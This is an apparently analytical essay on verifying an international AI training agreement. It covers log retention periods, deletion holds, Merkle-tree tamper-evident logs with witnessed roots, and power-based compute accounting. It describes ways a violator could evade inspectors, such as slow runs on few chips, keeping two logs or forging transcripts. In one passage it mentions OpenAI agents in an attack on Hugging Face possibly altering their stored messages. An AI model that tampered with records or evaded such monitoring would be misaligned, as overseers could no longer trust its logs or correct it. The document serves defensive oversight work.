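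Ordinary runs last weeks or months, but L should reflect what a violator might do. A violator could use fewer chips by training more slowly. By Shavit's figures, a run of just under 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 about 115,000 days at full rate, or 314 H100s one year. That is few enough chips to pass for a modest research project at a large company. A run could be slower still, but better chips and methods would appear in the meantime and make the model less valuable. The example sets L at 12 months.

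The time until inspection depends on how many chips the inspectorate examines. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 randomly chosen chips a year, or about 64 a month, would catch a run of this size within 30 days with 90% probability. The calculation assumes that the run took 30 days and so used many chips. If the operator spreads it over a year on 314 chips, each monthly sample has about a 17% chance of catching it. Twelve samples raise the chance to about 90%, and another twelve after the run has ended raise it to about 99%. These later samples are useful only if the operator still has the records that explain what the inspectors find. The example therefore sets I at 12 months as well.

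(The estimate treats a copied piece of the model from any point in the run as evidence. That is correct if the agreement forbade the run from the start, for instance because nobody had approved it. If the agreement only limits a run's size, copies made before the run crosses the limit show no violation, and the inspectorate needs more samples.)

EU law offers a yardstick for opening a dispute. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a company, the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will. Adding a year to settle the dispute gives D = 16 months, and

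R = 12 + 12 + 16 = 40 months.

Suppose the run starts on 1 January 2028 and finishes at the end of 2028. Inspectors sample the chips until the end of 2029, raise a formal query by the end of April 2030 and settle it by the end of April 2031. The operator must then keep the logs of 1 January 2028 for the full 40 months. With a six-month period like the EU's, those logs would be gone in July 2028, halfway through the run, and the last of the run's logs would be gone in mid-2029. An inspector who sampled one of the 314 chips in October 2029 would find a trace on the chip but have no logs to compare it with.

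With more staff, the inspectorate could shorten the retention period. If it sampled twice as many chips, it would reach about 99% by the end of the run, and most of the second 12 months would be unnecessary. It can also shorten the period by using deletion holds, which are orders to keep particular records beyond their normal expiry. If holds reliably protect disputed records, the period for all other records doesn't have to include the year for settling a dispute, and 28 months would be enough. Using holds while keeping the 40-month period would leave room for a two-year run. The least certain number in the example is the year for settling a dispute, because states have no experience of disputing training logs.

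### A schedule in tiers

A single retention period would be too long for bulky sensor readings and too short for small records that may become useful much later. The illustrative schedule below therefore divides the records by size and purpose.

| Records | Period | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all required records, declarations of training runs, daily chip-hour totals | 10 years | Small, and useful if evidence appears late |
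| Job accounting, launch scripts, customer identities, hourly power averages | 40 months | The derivation above |
| Training transcripts | Until the inspectorate verifies the run, or 40 months if it does not | Needed to check what the chips computed |
| Raw chip, power and network readings | 6 months | A monthly check, four months to raise a query and a month's margin |

Keeping hashes for ten years lets the inspectorate check whether a file existed years earlier, even though nobody can turn a hash back into a file. In 2035, for example, a former employee might give the inspectorate a checkpoint from a secret model. If its hash matches an entry from 2028, the file existed then, and the operator cannot dismiss it as a recent forgery. The daily totals next to the hash may show how many chips the site was using at the time.

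The agreement would have to state that a missing file no longer counts as a gap once its own retention period has ended. Otherwise, an operator who deleted a file on schedule could face a presumption, because the surviving hash would prove that the file had existed. Operators would in effect have to keep everything for ten years, as they must keep hashes.

Training transcripts need the most precise definition. Shavit notes that an operator could disguise a long run by reporting it as several short ones, each beginning where the previous one stopped. To guard against this, he would require every model's starting values to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, which the inspectorate can check later, so the transcript should include the seed. He also suggests that the chip record a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins, which would make it much harder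 for the operator to invent a matching history later. This method does not obviously suit training in which new data arises during the run.

Shavit's design requires a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, however small, until researchers find another way to prove that a run was short. This is because a chip holds only a piece of a model, and the piece does not reveal the size of the run it came from. Operators do not know in advance which chips the inspectorate will sample, so in practice they would have to keep transcripts for all monitored chips. This may be the most burdensome part of the schedule. Shavit thinks it desirable to exempt some chips for teaching and small-scale research.

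Shavit expects operators to store transcripts until inspection, which leaves open what they may delete afterwards. Researchers have already found ways to fool an early method for checking transcripts, and later methods could be fooled too. If an operator deletes everything on the day it passes inspection, the inspectorate can't apply a better test later. As a compromise, the operator could delete most of the checkpoints but keep a few pairs, picked at random by the inspectorate, for the full 40 months.

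Some training data may be illegal to keep. The amendments to the EU AI Act allow developers to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the data was part of a training run, keeping the full transcript would break this rule, but deleting the data from it could break the agreement. States would have to resolve the conflict in their own laws, perhaps by letting developers keep a hash and a description in place of the deleted data.

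Raw readings have the shortest retention period, six months, which is still twelve times the default in Prometheus. Once the operator deletes them, nobody can check whether it calculated the hourly averages correctly. The inspectorate would have to check the averages before then, for example by comparing them with the raw readings for a random sample of hours each month.

### Suspending deletion

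A retention period that is normally long enough can be too short during an investigation, because deletion software keeps running until someone changes its settings. Once a site's raw readings reach the six-month limit, the software deletes another day of the oldest readings for each day the operator takes to answer a query.

Under US export controls, a company that receives a government request for a record may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. MiFID II instead lets the regulator extend the period from five years to seven. This fixed limit protects firms from indefinite storage but could be too short for a slow case.

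The European Parliament and Council gave the EU's AI Office a newer power of this kind. The Office can order an "operator" to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, and it can fine those that disobey. In the AI Act, "operator" covers companies that develop, supply or use an AI system, but not those that run data centers. The power applies to most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines, but not to general-purpose models as such. The Office would therefore need another legal basis to order the retention of records from a training run whose model never became part of such a system.

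In an AI agreement, a hold could begin automatically with the inspectorate's first query and specify the chips and dates it covers. The operator might have 24 hours to suspend deletion and report the oldest record of each type that it still has. If a listed record later went missing, the report would show that it disappeared during the hold. The hold could lapse after four months unless the inspectorate opened a formal dispute, in which case it would last until the dispute closed.

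A violator could also learn from a precise query which week the inspectors suspect, and prepare a forgery. The inspectorate could hide its suspicions by requesting a longer span of dates than it needs, or by placing routine holds on randomly chosen weeks. But wider holds burden operators more, and a state might use them to harass a rival. The agreement could limit the share of a site's chips under hold at any time and require an independent panel to approve anything above that limit.

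### Closed sites, sold chips and cloud tenants

An operator may go out of business before its retention periods end. Under Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer that stops trading must still keep its records until those periods end. A bankrupt firm may have no staff left to do this, so the rule also requires cloud companies that store a broker-dealer's records under an arrangement introduced in 2022 to promise to help a court-appointed trustee obtain them (SEC, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, 2023). The EU AI Act leaves each member state to decide how a bankrupt developer's documents remain available.

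An AI agreement could make the state responsible for preserving records, since the state is the treaty party and will outlast the company. Before a site closed, the operator would transfer its records to a national archive, and the inspectorate would compare their hashes with its own list. The same duty should apply when someone deletes a cloud cluster, because the scheduler's records may otherwise be deleted with it. If storage bills go unpaid after a bankruptcy, the storage company may delete the files, so large operators might have to pay a deposit to cover storage for the rest of the retention period.

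Selling a chip can separate the evidence stored on it from the operator that has to explain that evidence. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners, which participants would update when a chip changes hands or breaks. In his design, the chip can store its hashes in its own memory or send them to a trusted server. If the hashes are only on the chip, the buyer receives them while the seller still has the matching files. The inspectorate would need to read the memory before the owner sells or scraps the chip. A handover entry signed by both companies, with the serial number and exact time, would leave no gap in chip-hours between the seller's records and the buyer's.

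In a rented data center, the operator has the job accounts and power readings, while the tenant usually has the code, data and checkpoints. Records are similarly divided when a broker-dealer stores its records with another company, and the SEC requires that company to sign an undertaking. The cloud version includes a promise not to obstruct examiners. In an AI agreement, the operator could accept large training jobs only from tenants that have signed a comparable promise to keep their transcripts and produce them on request.

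A tenant that must keep encrypted files should also have to keep the key for as long as it must keep the files. Cloud companies may use the lighter undertaking only if the broker-dealer can reach its records without their help, including help with decryption. AI training usually raises the opposite problem, because an operator may store a tenant's checkpoints without having the key. If the tenant loses the key, the files are intact but unreadable, so they count as a gap in the records.

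Small tenants could be exempt from keeping transcripts, at least on chips outside the random sampling. Renting eight H100s for a week provides 1,344 chip-hours, or at most about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of a 10^25 FLOP run. But a violator could divide a large job among many tenant accounts that each stay below the limit, so the operator would still need to keep all tenants' job accounts and verified identities for the full 40 months. Inspectors could then add up rentals that belonged to the same customer.

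## Making later changes to a log detectable

An operator that must keep a log for 40 months could edit it at any time in that period. Edits on paper tend to leave traces. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) gives the example of a laboratory notebook with sewn-in, numbered pages, which make it hard to remove a page unnoticed. A digital file can be edited without leaving such traces. The paper proposes having outsiders record a file's hash and date soon after the file is written, and later designs extend this to logs with many millions of entries. The operator keeps the log, and outsiders need to store only a few bytes to detect a later change.

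### Chaining the entries

The inspectorate could simply collect a hash of every record, but a large site may produce a thousand entries a second. A hash chain reduces the amount to a single hash. For each new entry, the operator hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

c1 = H(x1), c2 = H(c1, x2), c3 = H(c2, x3), and so on,

where x1 is the first entry and H is the hash function. As an illustration, take a log with one entry for each of the first eight days of March. The last hash, c8, depends on c7, which depends on c6, and so on back to the first entry. If the operator later lowers the number of chip-hours in the entry for 5 March, c5 changes, and so do c6, c7 and c8. Deleting the entry or moving it has the same effect. An inspectorate that received c8 on 8 March can recompute the chain from the eight entries and compare the results.

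Haber and Stornetta designed their chain for a service that timestamps other people's documents. A client sends the hash of a document, and the service returns a signed certificate with the time, the hash and some data from the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made it. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into certificates that other clients already hold. The service also cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not arrived yet.

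Haber and Stornetta point out one remaining fraud, in which the service prepares a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A data center operator could do this easily if no outsider held any part of its chain, since an ordinary computer can recompute a million links in about a second. A chain therefore protects only the entries that come before a hash that an outsider holds.

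Chains are also slow to check. To show that the entry for 5 March belongs to the log that ends in c8, the operator has to account for every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

### Arranging the hashes in a tree

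A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs. The operator hashes each of the eight entries to get h1 to h8, then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12. It does the same with the other pairs and continues upwards until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
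     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose the inspectorate holds the root and wants to know whether entry 5 is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. These three make up an inclusion proof, which the inspectorate checks in four steps:

1. Hash entry 5 to get h5.
2. Hash h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678.
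4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 5 was in the log when the operator computed the root, and the inspectorate did not need to see the other seven entries. To pass off a different entry as number 5, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash (a collision), which nobody is known to be able to do with a sound hash function. Real systems also put one marker byte in front of single entries and a different one in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can present a pair as an entry.

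A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the inspectorate also received a root on 6 March, when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. On 8 March it receives the root for eight entries, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The inspectorate hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. It then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with that result, and checks the final hash against the new root. If both match, the first six entries must be identical in both logs, because the same h1234 and h56 went into both calculations. If the operator had altered entry 3 on 7 March, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 would match both roots.

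Each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, an inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. For a billion entries, slightly fewer than 2^30, the limits are 30 and 31 hashes. With the common 32-byte hashes, each proof is less than a kilobyte. A hash chain of the same length would need half a billion hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach measured proofs of about 3 kilobytes in their log of 80 million events.

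Building the tree also takes little computation. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one core of an ordinary processor, and it spent 83% of that time on digital signatures. A site that records one reading from each of 10,000 chips every ten seconds produces 1,000 entries per second, which the prototype could have handled. A busier site could reduce the signing work by signing one root for each batch of entries.

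The tree can also handle records that expire at different times, as in the illustrative schedule of retention periods. Crosby and Wallach attach a tag to each entry and a summary of the tags to each hash higher up, and include both in the hashing. The tag could be the date an entry's retention period ends, and the summary could be the latest such date in that branch. The operator could then discard any branch whose latest date has passed, keep only its hash and date, and prove that it deleted nothing it still had to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted about 98% of four million events, which allowed about 95% of the tree to be deleted too. But an operator could label a 40-month record as a six-month one, delete it early and still produce a valid proof, so the inspectorate would have to check the tags while the entries still exist.

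### Handing over the root

An operator that keeps its root private can rewrite the log and compute a new root. It therefore has to give the root to someone outside its control at fixed times. If it could choose when to do so, it could alter the records first. A fixed schedule also lets the recipient notice a late or missing root immediately, without an inspection.

An agreement might require a root every hour, together with the time and the number of entries. A year's roots from one site would total about 280 kilobytes. They would reveal almost nothing about the site's work, although an outsider can sometimes guess a short, predictable entry from its own hash. The operator could still rewrite anything it had written since the last root, so it would have up to an hour to change an entry undetected.

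*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that limits which log entries an intruder can alter undetected after taking over a machine. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a starting key. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with a hash of it and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon gets only the current key and cannot compute the earlier keys needed to forge the morning's entries. The intruder can delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

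This method cannot protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. It also depends on the machine destroying its old keys. An operator that owns the machine could keep copies, so the method helps an honest operator guard against hackers or its own staff more than it helps an inspectorate guard against the operator.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face left doubt about whether OpenAI's agents had altered their stored messages. If the message system had kept an append-only log and sent hourly roots to an outside party, METR could have confirmed that entries from before the agents gained administrator rights had not been changed, though it could not have confirmed this for later entries.

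The inspectorate would also need to prove what it received. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggests combining many parties' hashes into one tree and printing its root in newspaper advertisements, which are then kept in libraries in many places. An inspectorate could likewise combine each hour's roots from all sites and publish the root of the resulting tree. With 1,000 sites, each operator would need only ten hashes to prove that its root was included, and the inspectorate could not later claim to have received a different one.

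### Showing everyone the same log

An operator could keep two logs, one for the inspectorate and one for the company's financial auditor. The first might record 4,096 chips as running weather forecasts in March, while the second records the same chips as training a language model for a paying customer. Each log has its own roots and passes every inclusion and consistency check, because the checks only compare a log with its own earlier roots.

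The deception fails as soon as the two outsiders compare roots. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, anyone can verify the signatures and see that it kept two versions of the log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, recipients therefore pass the roots on to auditors. At least one auditor has to be honest, collect roots from different sources and demand consistency proofs between them. Alternatively, the operator can publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

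An agreement between rivals could make the comparison automatic by appointing witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it signed for a site. When a new root arrives, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. The inspectorate accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and the inspectorate requires four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, the operator has to corrupt at least 2k − n witnesses to get two conflicting roots accepted. Requiring four of five signatures also allows one witness to be offline without delaying the log.

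The witnesses could be agencies of different states, including rivals of the operator's home state, because they see only hashes and learn no secrets. The witnesses do not need to trust one another, but the parties must agree on which agencies serve.

Haber and Stornetta propose instead that the document's own hash determine, through a random-number generator, which k members of a large group must sign. If half of the group is corrupt and k is 40, a forger would need to try about a trillion documents to find one whose witnesses are all willing to cheat. This suits a service with thousands of members. A fixed panel is safer for a small group, such as a treaty system with five signers per root. If half of that group were corrupt, an operator would need only 32 attempts on average, and could make each one by changing a meaningless character in its log.

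Operators could also witness each other's logs. In a variant by Schneier and Kelsey, two machines exchange the latest hashes of their chains, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. To rewrite an old entry, an operator would then need the help of every other operator that holds a later hash from its chain. Competing companies may be less likely to give this help than sites under one government.

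### Certificate Transparency

The best-known public use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting false website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Many organisations, called certification authorities, can issue certificates, and a careless or hacked authority might issue one to an impostor. The authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where site owners can search for certificates they never requested.

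A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. If the log later cannot produce an inclusion proof for that certificate, the timestamp is evidence against whoever runs the log. An operator could demand a similar receipt from the inspectorate for every root it hands over. Laurie and colleagues say the mechanism could work for any kind of data. They also acknowledge that someone running a log dishonestly can show different versions to different users, a problem they leave to other mechanisms. Their version 2.0 is experimental, and most logs in daily use follow other specifications that use the same kind of tree.

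The system has worked well for finding improperly issued certificates. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. The security company Symantec had issued it during a test, and further searches found many more. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to carry timestamps from more than one log, which gives website owners a strong reason to use authorities that submit every certificate to the logs.

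In 2021 a single bit flipped in one of the logs run by the company DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the wrong value, so it could not repair the log and had to stop adding to it. Although nobody had tampered with the log, the mathematical check failed just as it would have after tampering. An operator should therefore recompute each root on a second machine before handing it over, and an AI agreement needs a way to handle such accidents.

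The other incident concerns 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service run by the company Cloudflare. A Croatian authority issued certificates for this address without permission, and they were publicly visible in the logs for more than a year before anyone reported them in September 2025. The logs had recorded the certificates as intended, but nobody with a reason to object was checking. Similarly, an inspectorate could store millions of roots and never ask for a proof. Crosby and Wallach insist that every root have some chance of being audited, because an operator that knows which roots nobody will check can safely tamper with the entries behind them. Random checks would be enough to make regular tampering very risky.

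### Write-once storage and audit trails

American securities law relies on the storage system instead of on hashes held by outsiders. For many years, Rule 17a-4 allowed broker-dealers to keep electronic records only in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, known as write once, read many. The SEC (2022) then added an alternative, the audit trail, under which a firm may change or delete a record as long as its system can recreate the original. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that broker-dealers had long considered write-once records an unnecessary expense. According to the SEC, the audit trail lets many of them keep records in their ordinary business systems.

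Write-once storage protects the original record. If an operator writes its job accounts to a disc that physically cannot be rewritten, an inspector who holds the disc knows that its contents are unchanged. But the disc alone does not prove when it was written or that it is the only version. The operator could write a second disc with different figures and destroy the first. Many write-once products use ordinary hard disks and rely on software to prevent rewriting, which an insider with full access may be able to get around. Crosby and Wallach observe that the security of such equipment depends on its correct operation.

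The audit trail must record every change and deletion, its date and time, and the person responsible, if any. It must also hold anything else needed to authenticate a record and recreate the original. If an employee changes the entry for 5 March from 98,304 chip-hours to 24,576 on 10 March, the system must keep both figures, the time of the change and the employee's name. An inspector learns much more from this than from a mismatched hash, which shows that the entry changed but not what it used to contain. However, the inspector has to trust that the system recorded every change, and the firm's own administrators run it.

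| Method | What happens to the original | What an outsider can conclude | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | It stays on the medium | The contents of this medium have not changed | The equipment, and that this is the original medium |
| Audit trail | The system can recreate it | Who changed what, and when | The software and its administrators |
| Merkle tree with witnessed roots | It may be lost | Whether the log still matches the roots handed over earlier | The hash function and enough of the witnesses |

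The SEC can tolerate the weaknesses of its two standards partly because it can question employees under oath and the other party to a trade usually has its own record. An international inspectorate may have neither advantage when a state protects the operator. A sensible agreement would use write-once storage or an audit trail to preserve the records, and witnessed roots to show that the operator has not replaced them. An operator that finds an error could still correct it by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, and both would remain in the log.

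### Lost originals and false entries

If an operator destroys entry 5 after handing over the root, the inspectorate can prove that the entry is missing but cannot restore it, so it will not learn whether the entry described a forbidden training run or routine maintenance. Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography can detect the deletion of a log entry but not prevent it, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout.

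Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta cited Ronald Rivest's MD4 as an example of a hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but by the mid-1990s a researcher had found collisions for it. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing an old timestamp by stamping its certificate again with a newer method. Bayer and colleagues later corrected this method so that the new stamp covers the document as well as the certificate. Otherwise, someone who can produce collisions could attach the certificate to a different document.

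This is a problem for a schedule that keeps hashes for ten years but most of the files for 40 months or less, because the operator cannot compute a new hash for a file it has deleted. Recording two hashes from different functions at the start would reduce the risk, since a forger would need one false file that matched both. The second hash would add only about 32 bytes per record.

A hash also can't show whether an entry was true when the operator wrote it. If a user calls a training job "weather-test", the log will preserve the false name. Haber and Stornetta explain that timestamps are most useful for documents that nobody has a motive to falsify until much later, such as routine business letters that turn out to be incriminating. An operator that plans a forbidden run knows from the start which entries will incriminate it, so it can falsify them as it writes them or leave them out of the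 log. Detecting omissions requires a different kind of check.

Hourly roots still make such an operator's task harder, because the operator has to settle on a false account within the hour, while the run is still in progress. If inspectors obtain the utility's meter readings two years later, or a former employee brings them a checkpoint, the operator cannot revise the log to match.

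## Checking that nothing was left out of the log

An inspectorate can notice a missing log entry only if something else shows that the entry should exist. When entries are numbered and status messages are sent regularly, a gap in either shows that something is missing. But if an operator keeps a job out of the log from the start, the evidence has to come from outside the log, such as from an electricity meter, the chip's memory or a device on the network cable.

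### Numbered entries and regular messages

Slurm numbers jobs in the order users submit them. If its accounting database contains jobs 417 and 419 but not 418, an inspector knows which entry to ask for. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, uses numbering within a training run. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the program adds a ledger entry with the step number, the documents used, some test results and a fingerprint of the updated model. Anyone reading the ledger can see if step 5,000 is missing. According to the proposal, an intact ledger does not prove that the computer performed each step correctly.

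Entry numbers cannot reveal whether entries are missing from the end of a log. If the last entry is 417, the inspectorate cannot tell whether job 418 ever existed. An agreement could therefore require every server to send a "still running" message, or heartbeat, at fixed intervals. Each message would give the time, the state of the chips and the number of the latest log entry. If the messages stopped, the inspectorate could tell when the gap began and ended and how much chip time it covered. For example, if a server with eight chips sends nothing between 14:05 and 17:05, the gap is 24 chip-hours. Idle servers would have to send messages too, because otherwise an operator could claim that a server was idle during any gap. If the messages go into the log before the operator hands over its hourly root, the operator cannot add missing ones later.

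Servers also stop sending messages when they break. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, which used 16,384 chips and was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 50,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so at the same rate it would have about 144 interruptions in that time. The inspectorate would need a quick way to recognise ordinary interruptions, for example by checking that a repair record exists and that the server's power use dropped when its messages stopped.

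Shavit describes a stricter arrangement. When a chip records a hash of the model in its memory, it can also send the hash to a server that the inspectorate trusts, and it must wait for the server to confirm receipt before resuming work. A missing message then stops the chip instead of leaving a gap in the log. But a network fault would also stop legitimate work, and because the chips in a large training run work in step, one waiting chip can hold up thousands.

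A more basic weakness of ordinary heartbeats is that they come from the operator's own machines. A server can report that it is idle when it is not. To catch this, the inspectorate needs a measurement that does not depend on the operator's software.

### Power readings as an independent check

A busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on computing clusters, reports that AMD's MI300X chip draws about 170 watts when nearly idle, and that a language model answering queries repeatedly pushed it above its rated power limit. If the log lists a hall with 1,000 of these chips as idle for a weekend, the chips should draw about 170 kilowatts. If a meter on their supply shows 600 kilowatts, something is probably missing from the log.

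A low reading is harder to interpret. The same study measured a physics program that used the chip in short, intense bursts and left it near idle power most of the time. The hourly average for such a job could look much like that of an idle chip. *Minos* concludes that no single figure, whether average, median or peak, can characterise a workload. An inspectorate would therefore want frequent readings.

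An operator might also admit that its chips were busy but misreport the work, for example by declaring that they served customers when they were training a model. Energy use can help detect this too. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), training uses about three times as much energy as inference (running a finished model) for the same number of tokens. Inference needs one pass through the model, while training also needs a second calculation, twice as large, to work out how to change each parameter. An operator that declares a month of customer queries but uses three times the energy they need would have to explain the difference. The comparison depends on an accurate token count, which the inspectorate would have to verify separately.

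Training causes regular swings in power, which are another clue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how these swings would appear at a facility's main meter. In one of its examples, the training signal repeats about once a second, whereas ordinary inference has no such regular signal. Equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken the signal, which is a reason to put some meters close to the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including during episodes of training hidden in declared inference. A result from one chip is a useful start, but a real site has thousands of chips running different jobs and sharing cooling and power equipment.

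### Balancing a site's accounts

Power readings can expose a false "idle" entry. Finding out whether the declared jobs explain all of a site's work takes compute accounting, for which Baker and colleagues set out three methods. The simplest begins with the number of chip-hours in which the chips were active, which the inspectorate could get from sealed electricity meters on each server's supply. The next step is to work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have needed:

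chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

The inspectorate can calculate the declared operations from the model, data and code, or rerun parts of the job with software that counts them. Efficiency, the share of the chip's peak rate that goes into useful operations, is harder to determine because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the programmers' skill. Training commonly reaches about 50%.

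A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The meters show that chips were active for 6.5 million of them. The operator is honest and has kept every record. At peak rate, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour.

| Job | Declared operations | Actual efficiency | Chip-hours used | Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
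| Training run | 5.76 × 10^24 | 40% | 4.0 million | 50% | 3.2 million |
| Serving customers | 1.44 × 10^24 | 20% | 2.0 million | 25% | 1.6 million |
| Small experiments | 0.18 × 10^24 | 10% | 0.5 million | 20% | 0.25 million |
| Total | 7.38 × 10^24 | | 6.5 million | | 5.05 million |

For the training run, the inspectorate divides 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP by half of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour and gets 3.2 million chip-hours, although the run took 4 million. Over the whole site, 1.45 million active chip-hours, or 22% of the total, remain unexplained because the operator's code was slower than the inspectorate expected. The operator has done nothing wrong, but four such months would leave enough unexplained capacity for a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 50% efficiency.

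The inspectorate has a good reason to assume high efficiency, even though doing so produces false alarms. If it assumed 30% for the training run, it would attribute 5.3 million chip-hours to a job that took 4 million. The operator could use the extra 1.3 million for undeclared work, and the totals would still match.

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice, not a large overestimate. They also suggest that the inspectorate could help operators reach that efficiency, perhaps with compensation, since the help may amount to sharing technology with a rival. In the example, rerunning part of the training code on the same type of chip might show that 42% is realistic. The training run would then account for 3.8 million chip-hours instead of 3.2 million. If the code ran much faster in the test than the operator declared, the inspectorate would have a reason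 to ask about the remaining time.

Some of the difference will never disappear. Meta noticed that training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At the site in the example, 1% of the active total is 65,000 chip-hours. Serving customers is even less predictable. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how chips doing this work shift rapidly between heavy computing, lighter computing and idling. Their efficiency therefore depends partly on how many customers are online, which the operator does not control.

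The second method estimates operations from the energy the chips used, so it doesn't require guessing their efficiency. It does require knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy, which varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's condition. It can also make honest operators look as if they left work out of the log. Training programs often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory, and the repeats use energy without adding to the declared total. An agreement could forbid repeats, but that would make training substantially less efficient.

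In the third method, the inspectorate counts a chip-hour as explained only if its power use or network traffic matches the pattern expected of a job it has already verified. This relies on the pattern-recognition techniques above, which are still at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart warn that for most methods of classifying work, it is not trivial to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to commit a violation. At least for now, a shortfall in the accounts seems more useful as a reason to open an inquiry than as evidence to decide it.

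### Matching traces on the chip to training transcripts

Compute accounting can show that work is missing from the log, but not which model the chips were training. To identify the model, the inspectorate needs a trace of the model itself. The idea of collecting such traces and making the operator explain them comes largely from Shavit's 2023 design. Baker and colleagues draw on that design, as do Scher and Thiergart.

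Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot, a hashed copy of its piece of the model, about once every ten days. Over 30 days, the chance that a chip in constant use has recorded at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 95%. An inspector later confirms the chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for physical tampering, and the operator supplies the matching transcripts.

Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspectorate reruns only the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, on computers that both sides trust. Shavit takes this method from research on "proof of learning", which aims to let developers prove that they trained a model. A run that the operator never logged would still leave snapshots on the operator's chips, and the operator could not produce an honest transcript for those snapshots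 without revealing the run.

Shavit is less definite about what should follow when no transcript matches a snapshot. Refusing to supply a transcript would count as an indication of guilt, like refusing any other verification step. If many chips are lost or destroyed, Shavit proposes investigating whether the operator is lying. A lost transcript falls between these two cases, because the operator has not refused anything but the inspectorate cannot interpret the snapshot. Shavit does not appear to specify a consequence for this case, so an agreement would need to set one.

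Later work has done more to improve transcript checks than to settle what happens when there is no transcript. Shavit had to allow for an operator willing to use more compute on a fake transcript than on the original run. Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting could limit this, because the operator would also have to explain the chip-hours used for the forgery. They also collect further tests the inspectorate could use, such as requiring the order of the training data to be verifiably random, or checking that each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data used just before it. Experiments with these tests have been limited.

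*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) requires the developer to commit in advance to the data and the course of training. It also uses cryptographic proofs, which could in principle show that the developer followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or requiring a rerun. For now, such proofs are far from practical at the scale an agreement would cover. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is substantially harder than proving inference because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some existing methods work only for tiny models.

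Shavit's approach also depends on chips that can protect their own logging software from their owners. If existing chips cannot do this, Baker and colleagues' calculation suggests how much replacing them could cost: 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would come to $120 billion. That cost is a strong argument for equipment that inspectors can add to existing sites.

### Fingerprinting traffic as it leaves the site

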